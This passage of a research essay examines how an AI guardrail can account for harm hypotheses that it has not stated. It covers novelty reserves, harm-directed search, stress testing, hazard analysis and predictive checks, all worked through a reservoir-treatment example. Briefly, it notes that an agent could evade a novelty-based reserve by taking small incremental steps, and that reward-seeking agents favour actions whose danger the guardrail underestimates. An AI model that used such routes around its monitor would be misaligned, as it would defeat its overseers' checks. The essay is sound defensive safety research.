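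Independent arguments can reduce the problem. The black-hole analysis includes three: such holes would evaporate, any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop, and dangerous ones would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. For the reservoir, a trial in a closed tank would provide an argument that doesn't depend on the sampler.

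Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would prohibit every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly treats doing nothing as one option among others, and argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough, contested probabilities.

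### Adding a reserve to the guardrail

The same formula gives a guardrail with a reserve. If *m* is the probability that none of the stated hypotheses is true, *h* the average harm probability under the stated ones, and *g* the probability of harm if none of them is true, then

estimated harm = (1 − *m*) × *h* + *m* × *g*

Setting *g* to 1 gives the earlier bound for missed mass, and a reserve above the threshold then blocks every action. Shimony's fairly high prior for the catch-all would also block every action unless the data greatly reduced it.

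A lower value of *g* avoids the paralysis, but the outcome then depends on which value is chosen. For the reservoir, *h* is about 0.0017 without C. With a reserve of 0.10, the guardrail rejects the chemical only if *g* is above 0.085. The correct value is 0.60, which nobody could know without knowing C. Someone who treated harm and safety as equally likely would set *g* to 0.5, and the guardrail would block everything. Someone who assumed that unstated hypotheses predict as much harm as stated ones would set *g* equal to *h*, and the reserve would have no effect.

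If *m* and *g* are the same for every action, the reserve only has the effect of lowering the threshold, as an unrestricted total variation neighbourhood does. And if the guardrail compared each action with doing nothing, as in the pencil example, the second term would appear on both sides and cancel.

### Reserves that depend on novelty

A reserve could distinguish between actions if it were larger for unprecedented ones. This is reasonable because data count against any hypothesis that contradicts them, even one nobody has stated. Unstated hypotheses that remain probable should therefore mostly agree with A and B about actions people have often taken, but they can disagree about actions nobody has tried.

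Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn this into numbers. After *n* harmless trials and no harmful ones, it puts the probability of harm in the next trial at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that every rate of harm was equally plausible at the start. Suppose a guardrail uses it for *g* and keeps *m* at 0.10:

| Earlier harmless trials | *g* | Estimated harm | Decision at 0.01 |
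|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0515 | Reject |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.0106 | Reject |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.0098 | Approve |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.0034 | Approve |

Without C, the guardrail would approve the familiar small dose after ten harmless trials and reject the first full dose in a dense bloom, although neither A nor B predicts much harm from either dose.

This still leaves a need for judgment about unstated hypotheses. Some of them are disaster copies, which no record of past treatments can rule out. The guardrail has to treat these copies as improbable, as everyone who learns from experience does. In *Vindication*, Shimony defends a similar step on practical grounds, arguing that if unspecified suspicions could undermine every check of a hypothesis, scepticism would block inquiry altogether.

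It is harder to decide which actions are alike. Under A, a full dose in a dense bloom is much like the earlier treatments, because the chemical breaks down in the same way, but under C it is unlike any of them, because the amount of dying algae matters. A guardrail that measured similarity using only A and B would count the earlier treatments as evidence that the full dose is safe. Similarly, a measure of novelty based on the Castle Bravo designers' model would have ignored how much lithium-7 the bomb contained.

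The collider debate was partly about this question. Collider collisions look familiar because cosmic rays have caused far more collisions in nature, many at higher energies. But when a cosmic ray hits matter at rest, the debris flies off at high speed, whereas colliding beams can leave slow debris that has more time to react with its surroundings. The 1999 analysis accounted for this difference because its authors knew enough physics to see that speed might matter.

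A guardrail could try to avoid relying on its hypotheses by treating an action as new if any recorded variable, such as the dose, the temperature or the density of the algae, lay outside its past range. This would catch a full dose if all earlier doses had been small. But with 50 past treatments, an ordinary new one has a 2-in-51 chance of setting a record high or low on any one variable. With 100 independent variables, it has about a 98 percent chance of setting at least one record, so the guardrail would treat nearly every ordinary treatment as new. With 10,000 past treatments, that chance falls to about 2 percent.

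Such a check can also miss new combinations. If the operators had once used a full dose in clear water and had often used small doses in dense blooms, a full dose in a dense bloom would pass the check because each variable would be within its past range. Checking pairs of variables would catch this combination, but 100 variables form 4,950 pairs, and the danger might come from a combination of three.

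An agent could also avoid the reserve by moving in small steps. If it raised the dose by 5 percent each time, it would reach ten times the original dose in 48 steps, each only slightly different from the last. That may be a sensible way to test a chemical if the harm grows gradually and somebody measures it after each step. But it gives little warning if algae cells burst only above a certain dose.

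Many new actions are harmless, and waiting can be new too. A town facing its first dense bloom has never left one untreated, so a reserve that depended on novelty would have to apply to waiting as well as to treatment.

Operators could measure part of the reserve from experience. They need to know only how much harm the stated hypotheses fail to predict, not the separate values of *m* and *g*. Suppose they let the guardrail approve 200 first-of-a-kind actions at small scale, each with an estimated harm probability below 0.002, and three caused harm. The observed rate would be 0.015, which would justify adding more than 0.01 to the estimate for similar actions. If none caused harm, operators could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 0.015. Lowering that limit to 0.01 would take about 300 harmless trials.

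Ord and colleagues recommend a related test for risk arguments that also predict smaller and more common accidents, which is to compare those predictions with what happens. At the waterworks, a record of minor spills and cloudy water would show how well the guardrail predicts those problems, but it would contain no information about a full dose in a dense bloom if nobody had ever tried one.

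## Can a search aimed at harm find the missing hypotheses?

A reserve makes the guardrail more cautious about unstated hypotheses but does not identify them. The alternative is to search for them. An accurate sampler draws A or B nine times out of ten, and both predict that the reservoir chemical is safe. A harm-directed search instead concentrates on hypotheses that fit the data and predict harm from the agent's proposed action.

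In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio divides a guardrail's work into learning the posterior and searching, for each proposed action, for a hypothesis whose posterior multiplied by the probability of harm under it exceeds a threshold. Bengio compares this search to the worst-case thoughts that sometimes make people hesitate before acting.

### Sampling in favour of harm

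An ordinary sampler draws hypotheses in proportion to prior × likelihood. A harm-directed sampler could draw them in proportion to

prior × likelihood × (probability of harm)^λ

where the power λ controls how much harm counts. If λ is 0, this gives the posterior. If λ is 1, it gives the posterior that someone would hold after learning that the action had caused harm. Larger values favour harmful hypotheses more strongly:

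| λ | Share of draws that are C, if its posterior is 0.10 | Share of draws that are C, if its posterior is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 98% | 3.5% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 91% |

With a posterior of 0.0001, C would add almost nothing to the average probability of harm, but it would still belong in a credible set with an α of 0.00005. An ordinary sampler would need about 10,000 draws on average to produce C once, while a harm-directed sampler with λ at 1 would need about 29.

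To train a GFlowNet this way, developers would multiply its reward by the harm factor. Harm depends on the action, so the network would need the action and the situation as inputs, and developers would have to train it on many actions and situations in advance. It would also learn the sum of its rewards. For the reservoir, with λ at 1, that sum is 0.00615. Dividing it by the sum of the ordinary scores, 0.10, gives 0.0615, which is the averaging rule's estimate. If the ordinary sampler had missed C but the harm-directed one had found it, the estimate would be 0.00615 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.068, and the guardrail would still reject the chemical.

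The posterior-times-harm rule needs only the hypothesis with the largest product, so a program can also maximize the product directly. In their oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest doing this search at run time by sampling at a low or "annealed" temperature. Lowering the temperature raises every score to a higher power, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler draws only the highest-scoring hypothesis, which is how a GFlowNet can become an approximate optimizer.

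The score has to include the harm factor before the temperature falls. Squaring the posterior alone lowers C's share from 10 percent to about 2 percent, whereas squaring the product of posterior and harm factor raises it from 98 percent to nearly 100. A low temperature also deepens the valleys between modes, so a search that starts near A may never leave. Annealing starts at a high temperature, where moving between modes is easier, and lowers it gradually.

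A language model can do something similar without new training. Operators could ask it to suppose that the chemical has made the water unsafe and explain how, then score each explanation against the treatment records. In their Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt language models as short-term guardrails. They would reuse a GFlowNet method from automated red-teaming (the search for inputs that make a model misbehave) to sample short explanations that reduce uncertainty about whether an action is harmful.

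### Finding one hypothesis, or finding none

Once a search has proposed C, the guardrail can calculate its score, 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, without knowing the sum of all scores. The credible-set rule doesn't need that sum either. It includes C if C's score is at least α times the combined score of C and every more probable hypothesis, and dividing both sides by the sum wouldn't change the result. The combined score is 0.10, so with α at 0.05, C needs a score of at least 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and qualifies.

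Now suppose the sampler has missed B, which is harmless. The scores found add up to 0.07, so C's share rises from 0.10 to 0.143, and C needs a score of only 0.0035 to enter the credible set. Missing a harmless rival therefore makes the guardrail stricter. If C's score were 0.004, the exact rule would leave it out and approve the chemical, but a guardrail that had missed B would include it and reject the chemical. In general, any hypothesis in the exact credible set will also be in the guardrail's set if the search finds it, no matter what else is missing.

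The averaging rule has a similar property. C alone contributes 0.06 to the average, and the other hypotheses can only add to that. So one hypothesis with a product above the threshold justifies blocking the action. Bengio therefore treats missing modes as the serious danger. Spurious modes, where the network gives a bad hypothesis too much probability, mostly make the guardrail too cautious.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the search may have failed. Even a perfect search for the largest product would limit each hypothesis's product but not their total. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that if a search of a simulation finds the most likely failure, every other failure is at most as likely. But if 100 hypotheses each have a product of 0.0002, together they contribute 0.02, even though each is far below a threshold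 of 0.01.

Bengio says a failed search should inspire confidence only if the search method is excellent, and he would prefer a mathematical proof that no such hypothesis exists. The researcher David Dalrymple proposed exploring one approach, called branch and bound. The program divides the hypotheses into groups and calculates an upper limit on the product for each group. It discards every group whose limit is below the threshold and subdivides the rest.

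The prior limits how many hypotheses the search must consider. Neither a likelihood nor a probability of harm can exceed 1, so a hypothesis's product cannot exceed its prior divided by the sum of all scores. For the reservoir, that sum is 0.10, so only a hypothesis with a prior of at least 0.001 could have a product of 0.01. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have priors that high, and a computer could check them all. But the sum shrinks as data accumulate, because any exact sequence of results is improbable. After the 100 further treatments in the catch-all example, ten of which left traces of toxin, the sum would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. More than 10¹⁷ hypotheses could then have the required prior of at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The program would have to discard nearly all of them in large groups, by showing that every hypothesis in a group fits the data badly.

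### Stories about what could go wrong

A full hypothesis about the reservoir would include the weather, the pumps and the operators' habits, most of which have no bearing on the algae. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial explanations instead, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong when they face a risky decision. One example is "the bloom dies, the cells burst, and toxins reach the intake".

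A story covers every full hypothesis in which it happens, so its posterior is the sum of theirs. Suppose C consists of 1,000 detailed versions that differ in how much toxin there is and how long it lasts, each with a posterior of 0.0001. With α at 0.05, none of them would enter the credible set, but the story they share has a posterior of 0.10 and would enter easily. The search also doesn't have to find every version. If it found A, B and only 200 versions of C, those 200 would still contribute about 0.013 to the average probability of harm, which is enough to reject the chemical.

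Scoring a story directly is harder than scoring a full hypothesis because the story's likelihood is an average over everything it leaves open. Computing that average may require the kind of enormous sum that sampling was meant to avoid. A vaguer story, such as "something goes wrong with the algae", is more probable than the story about toxins, but it gives a much lower probability of unsafe water. The existing theorems cover only full hypotheses.

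### Stress tests for aircraft and cars

Engineers already search for failures in simulations. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a learning program chooses the random events in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or the manoeuvres of other pilots. The program gets a fixed reward if the simulation ends in a failure. If it doesn't, the program gets a penalty that is larger the further the simulation stayed from failure. At each step it also receives the log probability of the event it chose. It therefore learns to cause a failure first, and then to cause it by the most probable route.

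Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system had told every pilot to climb at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a failure was impossible or the search had missed it.

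The method also found failures in a flight management system that was still in development. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report that it found more failures than the baseline methods did, and more probable ones.

Lee and colleagues note that the penalty for distance can speed up the search greatly, because it shows which of two harmless simulations came closer to failure. A guardrail could use the predicted toxin concentration in the same way. A hypothesis that predicts a harmless trace would then score better than one that predicts none, and the search could build on the better hypothesis.

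These tests are easier than the guardrail's problem in one respect. Their simulator already specifies what can happen and how probable it is, so the search looks for a rare event *within* one hypothesis. A search through a simulation based on A would never find dying algae that release toxins, because A doesn't include them. To find C, a program has to search among different simulators.

Even within one simulator, a search aimed at failure can miss part of the danger. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) covers importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then gives each one less weight to compensate. In a test of whether a simulated self-driving car crashed less than once in 10⁸ runs, the paper's version of the method took about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary simulation.

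However, Arief and colleagues also prove that an importance sampler aimed at only one kind of failure can underestimate the risk while its diagnostics show no problem. For example, suppose a measurement follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails if the measurement is above 4 or below −3.6. The true probability of failure is about 0.00019. A sampler centred on 4 finds the upper failures easily, but the chance that any one draw falls below −3.6 is about one in 70 trillion. Its estimate would be about 0.00003, a sixth of the true value, and its draws would agree closely with one another. In one of their experiments, a sampler that found one of two main failure regions underestimated the probability by about 50 percent, although its reported relative error was often below 5 percent.

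Their remedy starts from conditions known to be safe. They assume that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme conditions do too. Every safe test then rules out failure under all milder conditions, and the method treats all other conditions as dangerous until tests or a trained classifier can safely exclude them. This gives an upper limit on the risk even when the search has missed some failures. At the reservoir, a safe test of a large dose in a dense bloom would clear every smaller dose in a thinner one. But the assumption would be wrong if a full dose destroyed both the algae and the toxin, while a half dose only burst the cells and released the toxin. A safe test of the full dose would then wrongly clear the half dose.

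Research on self-driving cars shows the same tendency to miss modes. In a simulated intersection, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared two failure samplers with the true distribution of collisions. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its draws towards the worst cases found so far, missed two prominent groups of collisions and produced too many improbable collisions. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into examples of failures, covered the range of collisions better. But a diffusion model also missed modes in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), where collisions with cars from the north were so common in the training data that the model missed collisions with cars from other directions. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous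 Vehicles* (2026) found failures in commercial driving software, and recommends further work on preventing samplers from missing modes in this way.

A harm-directed search could therefore concentrate on the easiest kind of harm to imagine, such as a chemical spill, and neglect the algae. Searching separately for each kind of harm would help, but someone would first have to decide what the kinds are.

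### Hazard analysis with language models

Safety engineers have methods for making such lists, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. In Leveson's account, most accidents in software-heavy systems begin with components that each work as designed but interact unsafely. The reservoir example fits this account, because the dosing equipment and the chemical could both work perfectly.

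STPA starts from the losses people want to prevent, such as illness from drinking water. Engineers identify hazards that could lead to those losses, then list who or what controls the system and which actions each controller can take. They ask whether each action could be dangerous if it is not taken, if it is taken, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. Asking when adding the chemical would be dangerous might lead someone to think of a dense bloom, even if nobody had thought of hypothesis C before.

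Language models can do much of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on real analyses by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy. That result is good evidence that a model can reproduce expert work, but weaker evidence that it can find what the experts missed.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of danger. The model has to describe an unsafe case in each slot or explain why there isn't one, so it can't omit a combination. But the model still has to generate the conditions that would make an action dangerous, and the slots cover only the controllers and actions it listed earlier.

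They then used the tool to analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair of models recovered 15. This suggests that better models are better at finding hazards, although the tool's instructions already contained the principles and the count relied on matching word patterns. In a separate comparison, models that received no principles still raised the most hazards specific to AI tools, so the instructions can't explain the whole result.

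*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) tested whether such lists help to detect danger in an experiment with robots. It asked reasoning models for up to 50 ways a robot might fail in a particular setting. A second program then judged whether descriptions of new situations were unsafe by comparing them with the list. Its accuracy generally improved as the lists grew longer, then levelled off. With the best comparison models, it gave an unsafe description a higher danger score than a safe one more than 90 percent of the time, which was better than with lists that people had written. These results are encouraging for a guardrail, although such a test can include only dangers that somebody thought to describe.

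### Contrived hypotheses

A thorough enough search for hypotheses that predict harm will find one for any action. For example, it will find the disaster copy G, which differs from A only in predicting that tomorrow's treatment will poison the water.

Lee and colleagues face the same problem in stress testing, where a search can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car could swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driving system could prevent the crash. So they look for the most probable failure instead of any failure. A guardrail has to rely on the prior to discount improbable hypotheses. The prior makes G so improbable that it hardly affects the averaging rule. If the sampler had found only A and B, it would take more than 10,000 copies like G to push the average over 0.01.

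The power λ also has to stay moderate. G makes harm certain, while C gives it a probability of 0.60, so each increase in λ favours G. If C's posterior is 0.0001, the search draws C and G about equally often when λ is 10. At higher powers it returns mostly contrived disasters like G.

The credible-set rule has a more serious problem, because the theorem may require an α so small that the credible set includes G. An ordinary sampler would hide this problem because it would almost never produce G in 1,000 draws, so the guardrail could still approve harmless actions. An effective harm-directed search would find G, and the guardrail would then block those actions, as the exact rule requires. Better search therefore makes the rule safer, but the rule may then block too many harmless actions to be usable.

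One reply is to compare the proposed action with the alternatives. Lee and colleagues use a version of stress testing to look for cases where one system fails and another doesn't. In 2,700 simulated encounters, it found 28 scenarios in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system it was replacing failed. A guardrail could similarly compare the best hypothesis that the chemical causes harm with the best hypothesis that leaving the reservoir alone does. As in the pencil example, G has an equally simple mirror image, in which *not* treating the reservoir poisons the water, so the two cancel. C has no equally plausible counterpart, so its posterior times harm, 0.06, would stand out. This works only if the comparison uses that product rather than harm alone, because G and its mirror image both make harm certain.

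Errors in scoring can also cause false alarms. A search through millions of candidate hypotheses will favour those whose plausibility the system has overestimated. Similarly, an agent that searches for high rewards favours actions whose danger the guardrail has underestimated. But a false alarm from a harm-directed search comes with a specific explanation, unlike one from a reserve or a lower threshold. Operators can check that explanation by asking a biologist or testing the chemical on a tank of algae.

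### A new search for every action

A guardrail can draw hypotheses from the posterior once and use them to judge many actions, but a harm-directed search has to start again for each action. In the two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues allowed 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps for each encounter, or up to 100,000 steps in total. In the robot experiment, a request for failure modes took about 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. At 10 seconds per action, checking an agent that proposed 10,000 actions a day would take about 28 hours for each day of actions.

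Several computers could share that work, and an amortized network could do most of it in advance. The guardrail could also keep every harmful hypothesis it finds. If it found C while judging the reservoir, it can apply C to a storage tank without another search. Operators might then reserve long searches for actions that are new or hard to reverse, though the guardrail would have to recognize those actions. Bengio proposes spending extra computing on difficult cases, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved on its network's first guess by exploring possible continuations of the game. The guardrail would also have to identify the difficult cases, and if its sampler has missed C, the chemical will look like an easy case.

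### Gaps that the searcher shares

The harm-directed search may miss C for the same reason as the ordinary sampler. Bengio acknowledges that if one network supplies both the posterior and the search for harm, the search will also miss any mode the posterior lacks. Neither reweighting nor flattening the network's own draws can solve this. Even if the network gives C a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, the harm factor with λ at 1 raises this only to about one in 2.8 million. The search has a good chance of reaching C only if it trains on the scores separately or starts from different points.

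Bengio's main answer is again to supply the system with every published scientific theory. The prior would favour these theories because a hypothesis can refer to a published paper instead of spelling out the theory. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, far fewer than a full description of how algae make toxins. But the search would still have to connect that paper with this reservoir.

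A second searcher may find what the first one missed if it has different training, as would a language model from another developer, a team of engineers using STPA, or a biologist. As with pooled samplers, only one searcher needs to find the missing hypothesis. But language models often make the same mistakes, so adding a person may help more than adding another model.

Operators can test a search by withholding some known hazards and counting how many it rediscovers. A search that finds 95 out of 100 is clearly useful, but people had already thought of every hazard in the test. The search probably finds a smaller share of the hazards that nobody has thought of, and no test of this kind can measure that share.

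## Can checks against data reveal that a hypothesis is missing?

A search for harm may miss the same hypotheses as the sampler, but data from the reservoir don't depend on which hypotheses anyone has thought of. If A and B are wrong, the treatment records may stop matching their predictions, and operators can notice this without knowing the right hypothesis.

### Simulating the records

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted hypotheses. Suppose the sampler has found only A and B, which both give each small dose a 0.1 probability of leaving a trace of toxin. The next 20 treatments leave six traces. The operators then take these steps:

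1. Draw a hypothesis from the sampler.
2. Use it to simulate 20 treatments.
3. Calculate a test quantity from the simulated records, here the number of traces.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the share of simulations with at least six traces.

That share is the p-value. Here it is about 0.011, so operators who raise an alarm for any p-value below 0.05 would raise one. If C is true and traces appear 30 percent of the time, the chance of an alarm is about 76 percent with 20 treatments and above 99.9 percent with 100.

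*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) outlines the history of predictive checks. In 1980, George Box compared real data with simulations from the prior. In 1984, Donald Rubin simulated from the posterior instead, as Irwin Guttman had proposed in 1967. In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the check to quantities that depend on the hypothesis as well as the data.

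These checks are not part of Bayes' rule, which only moves probability among the hypotheses already on the list. If the list contains only A and B, their posteriors sum to one however badly both predict the records. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that statisticians therefore need a way to reject a whole list before they have a replacement. Around 1900, Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies showed physicists that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not exist yet. Gelman and Shalizi also describe their own work on American elections, in which their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that the effect varied, and a better model revealed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi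 than in Connecticut.

Some Bayesians reply that such tests are unnecessary if the prior covers everything the statistician believes. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can write down a prior that includes every distribution that might be correct. They also accept that every model is somewhat wrong, so some check will always fail given enough data. The important question is whether the model's errors affect the conclusion.

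Hypotheses D and E, from the example about extreme heat, show the difference. E has the right probability of harm but slightly overestimates how often the water turns cloudy. Over 10,000 treatments, it predicts about 5,500 cloudy results when there were about 5,000, an error of ten standard deviations. A check on cloudiness would reject E and pass D, which puts the probability of harm in extreme heat at 0.001 instead of 0.60. But a check on unsafe water in extreme heat would reject D. Six of the ten treatments in extreme heat made the water unsafe, and under D the probability of six or more is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Bayes' rule favoured D by about five million to one on the same records, so a well-chosen check can reveal an error that the posterior does not reveal. However, this check works only after at least one treatment has caused harm. Even one unsafe result in ten would be enough to raise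 an alarm, since its p-value under D is about 0.01.

### Choosing what to test

Somebody has to think of the right test quantity, and *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this. The language model reads a description of the data and the statistical model, then writes short programs that calculate test quantities. The system then computes a p-value for each. In one trial, the statistical model predicted radon levels in houses but ignored which floor each measurement came from. Of the system's 20 criticisms, five were statistically significant, and four of those correctly identified floor as the missing variable. When a language model criticized the same statistical model without significance tests, its criticisms often led to revisions that added irrelevant variables.

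Testing many quantities makes each test less sensitive. With 100 quantities, a standard correction for multiple tests lowers the alarm threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. An alarm after 20 treatments then requires eight traces instead of five, and the chance of detecting C falls from 76 to 23 percent.

### Using the data twice

A and B have fixed trace rates. Suppose the sampler had instead found a version of A with an adjustable rate, perhaps to allow for a faulty sensor. If 30 of 100 treatments leave traces, the posterior for that rate is concentrated near 0.3. Simulations then produce about 30 traces, and the p-value is close to 0.5. It would be close to 0.5 for almost any number of traces, because the check uses the same records to fit the rate and to test it.

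Moran and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that fits a bell curve to the data. If the test quantity is the average, the p-value approaches 0.5 as data accumulate, whether the data follow a bell curve or come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values. More generally, *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that p-values from these checks tend to bunch around 0.5 even when the model is right. A p-value of 0.2 may therefore indicate a problem with the model, even though it looks unremarkable.

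One correction works out how the p-values would be distributed if the model were correct and rescales them to match. Moran and colleagues show that this makes false alarms occur at the stated rate but doesn't help detect the Cauchy data. Their method, the holdout predictive check, fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on another. In the Cauchy example, its chance of detecting the error approaches 100 percent. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, it also detected overfitting that the standard and rescaled checks missed.

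Holding out data leaves less for fitting and testing, which can make errors harder to detect. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) proposes combining the results from several splits to offset some of that loss.

A holdout check still wouldn't catch the adjustable version of A if the operators tested only the total number of traces, since both parts of the records would have a rate near 0.3. They would need to test something that adjusting the rate can't account for, such as whether traces are more common in dense blooms. Suppose 25 of the 30 traces came from the 50 treatments in dense blooms and only five from the other 50. A single rate for all treatments would produce a difference this large about once in 100,000 simulations. Operators who suspected the algae would think of this comparison, but those who had never connected algae with toxins might not.

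### Rivals that agree about the past

A check measures only how badly the found hypotheses fit the data, so it can't measure how well a missing one fits. In the original reservoir example, the treatment records are three times as likely under A and B as under C. A and B fit them well, so a check raises no alarm, although C has a posterior of 0.10 and accounts for nearly all the risk. If the next 20 treatments left four traces, C's posterior would rise to about 0.14, but the p-value for A and B would be 0.13, which is still too high to raise an alarm.

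The check is even less useful if the missing hypothesis fits the past data exactly as well as the others. Let H be a version of C under which small doses leave traces no more often than under A or B. Under H, a full dose in a dense bloom, which nobody has tried, has a 0.60 probability of bursting enough cells to make the water unsafe. If H has C's prior of 0.25, its posterior stays at 0.25 however many small doses the operators record. A guardrail with the complete list of hypotheses would put the probability of harm at about 0.15 and reject the full dose, while one without H would put it at 0.0017 and approve the dose.

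If H is true, records of small doses follow exactly the distribution that A and B predict. The p-value depends only on those records and on simulations from A and B, so it has the same distribution as it would if A were true. A check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore raises an alarm 5 percent of the time, whatever quantity it tests, however many records it uses, and whether or not some data are held out.

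Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, also acknowledge that, in general, no check on predictions can distinguish two models that make the same predictions but have different causal structures. Gelman and Shalizi similarly warn that even a model that passes every possible check is not safe from criticism. They count a pass as evidence for a model only to the extent that a false model would probably have failed. Records of small doses provide no such evidence about a full dose.

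This case may be common, because past records consist mostly of actions people considered safe, while an agent searching for better results will often propose something new.

### Testing the sampler on invented data

Other checks test the sampler itself. The best known is simulation-based calibration. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the developers draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate data from it, and run the sampler on those data. They then rank the original hypothesis among the sampler's draws by some test quantity. If the sampler is accurate, the original is statistically like any other draw, so every rank should occur equally often over many repetitions. Breaking ties at random makes the method work for separate hypotheses such as A, B and C.

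Suppose the test quantity is the predicted probability of harm and the sampler makes 99 draws each time. A quarter of the simulations start from C, because its prior is 0.25. A sampler that never draws C produces only harm probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, so C's 0.60 always gets the top rank. That rank appears in about a quarter of the simulations instead of one in a hundred, and a few dozen simulations would be enough to show that the sampler is missing a hypothesis.

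The method draws the hypothesis for each simulation from the prior. If C had a prior of one in a billion, it would be drawn once in a billion simulations on average, and with a prior of zero it would never be drawn. The method also doesn't use the real records, so Modrák and colleagues recommend combining it with posterior predictive checks. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), which introduced the method, recommends the same.

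A sampler might also pass on average but fail on the real data. Records simulated from C contain many traces, which could make C easier to find than in the real records. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) address this by starting from the real data. They draw a hypothesis from the posterior, simulate additional data from it, and run the sampler again on the real and simulated data together. In one of their examples, 500 simulations from the prior revealed no problem with either of two ways of writing the same model. Starting from the posterior showed that each gave biased results on one of two datasets. The procedure takes seconds with an amortized sampler that accepts new data without retraining.

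However, the starting draws usually come from the sampler under test. A sampler that misses C on every dataset would then pass the check, because it gives the same results as accurate Bayesian inference with a prior of zero for C. It draws A or B, simulates data from that hypothesis, and recovers A and B in the right proportions. The check would reveal the omission only if some of the simulated data led the sampler to C. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased sampler would remain consistent with itself as data are added, but a sampler that always misses C does remain consistent.

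Developers can avoid this circularity by testing the network on hypotheses from another source. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting GFlowNets, describes estimating the network's chance of producing each object in a reference set and comparing that chance with the object's score. As with training losses, this exposes a missed hypothesis only if someone has supplied it.

### Data unlike the simulations

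Many amortized samplers learn from simulated datasets. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for training them, warns that their results can deviate from the correct posterior when real data differ from the simulations. The sampler may then be wrong even about the hypotheses it was trained on.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes an alarm for a missing hypothesis. A network compresses each dataset into a few summary numbers, and training makes the summaries of simulated datasets follow a bell curve. The alarm goes off if the summaries of real data lie too far from that curve. In a test with a model of human reaction times, the researchers replaced 10 percent of the responses with fast guesses. The sampler's typical error rose about tenfold, and the summaries shifted clearly.

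Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. They generated data from three altered versions, each of which left out one part of the model: public-health interventions, the reporting of cases, or a group of infected carriers. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and one time series, the test detected these alterations 99.8, 79 and 63 percent of the time, respectively. With five series, it detected all three almost every time. The real German data passed the test, and they concluded that the model was well specified. But the German data consisted of only one series, and with one series the test missed the version without carriers 37 percent of the time.

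The summaries also limit what the test can detect. In a simpler example, the sampler had to estimate two averages. When the network used two summary numbers, just enough for that task, the test could not detect errors in the assumed noise or spread of the data. With four, the test could detect these errors, but they also affected the sampler's estimates more.

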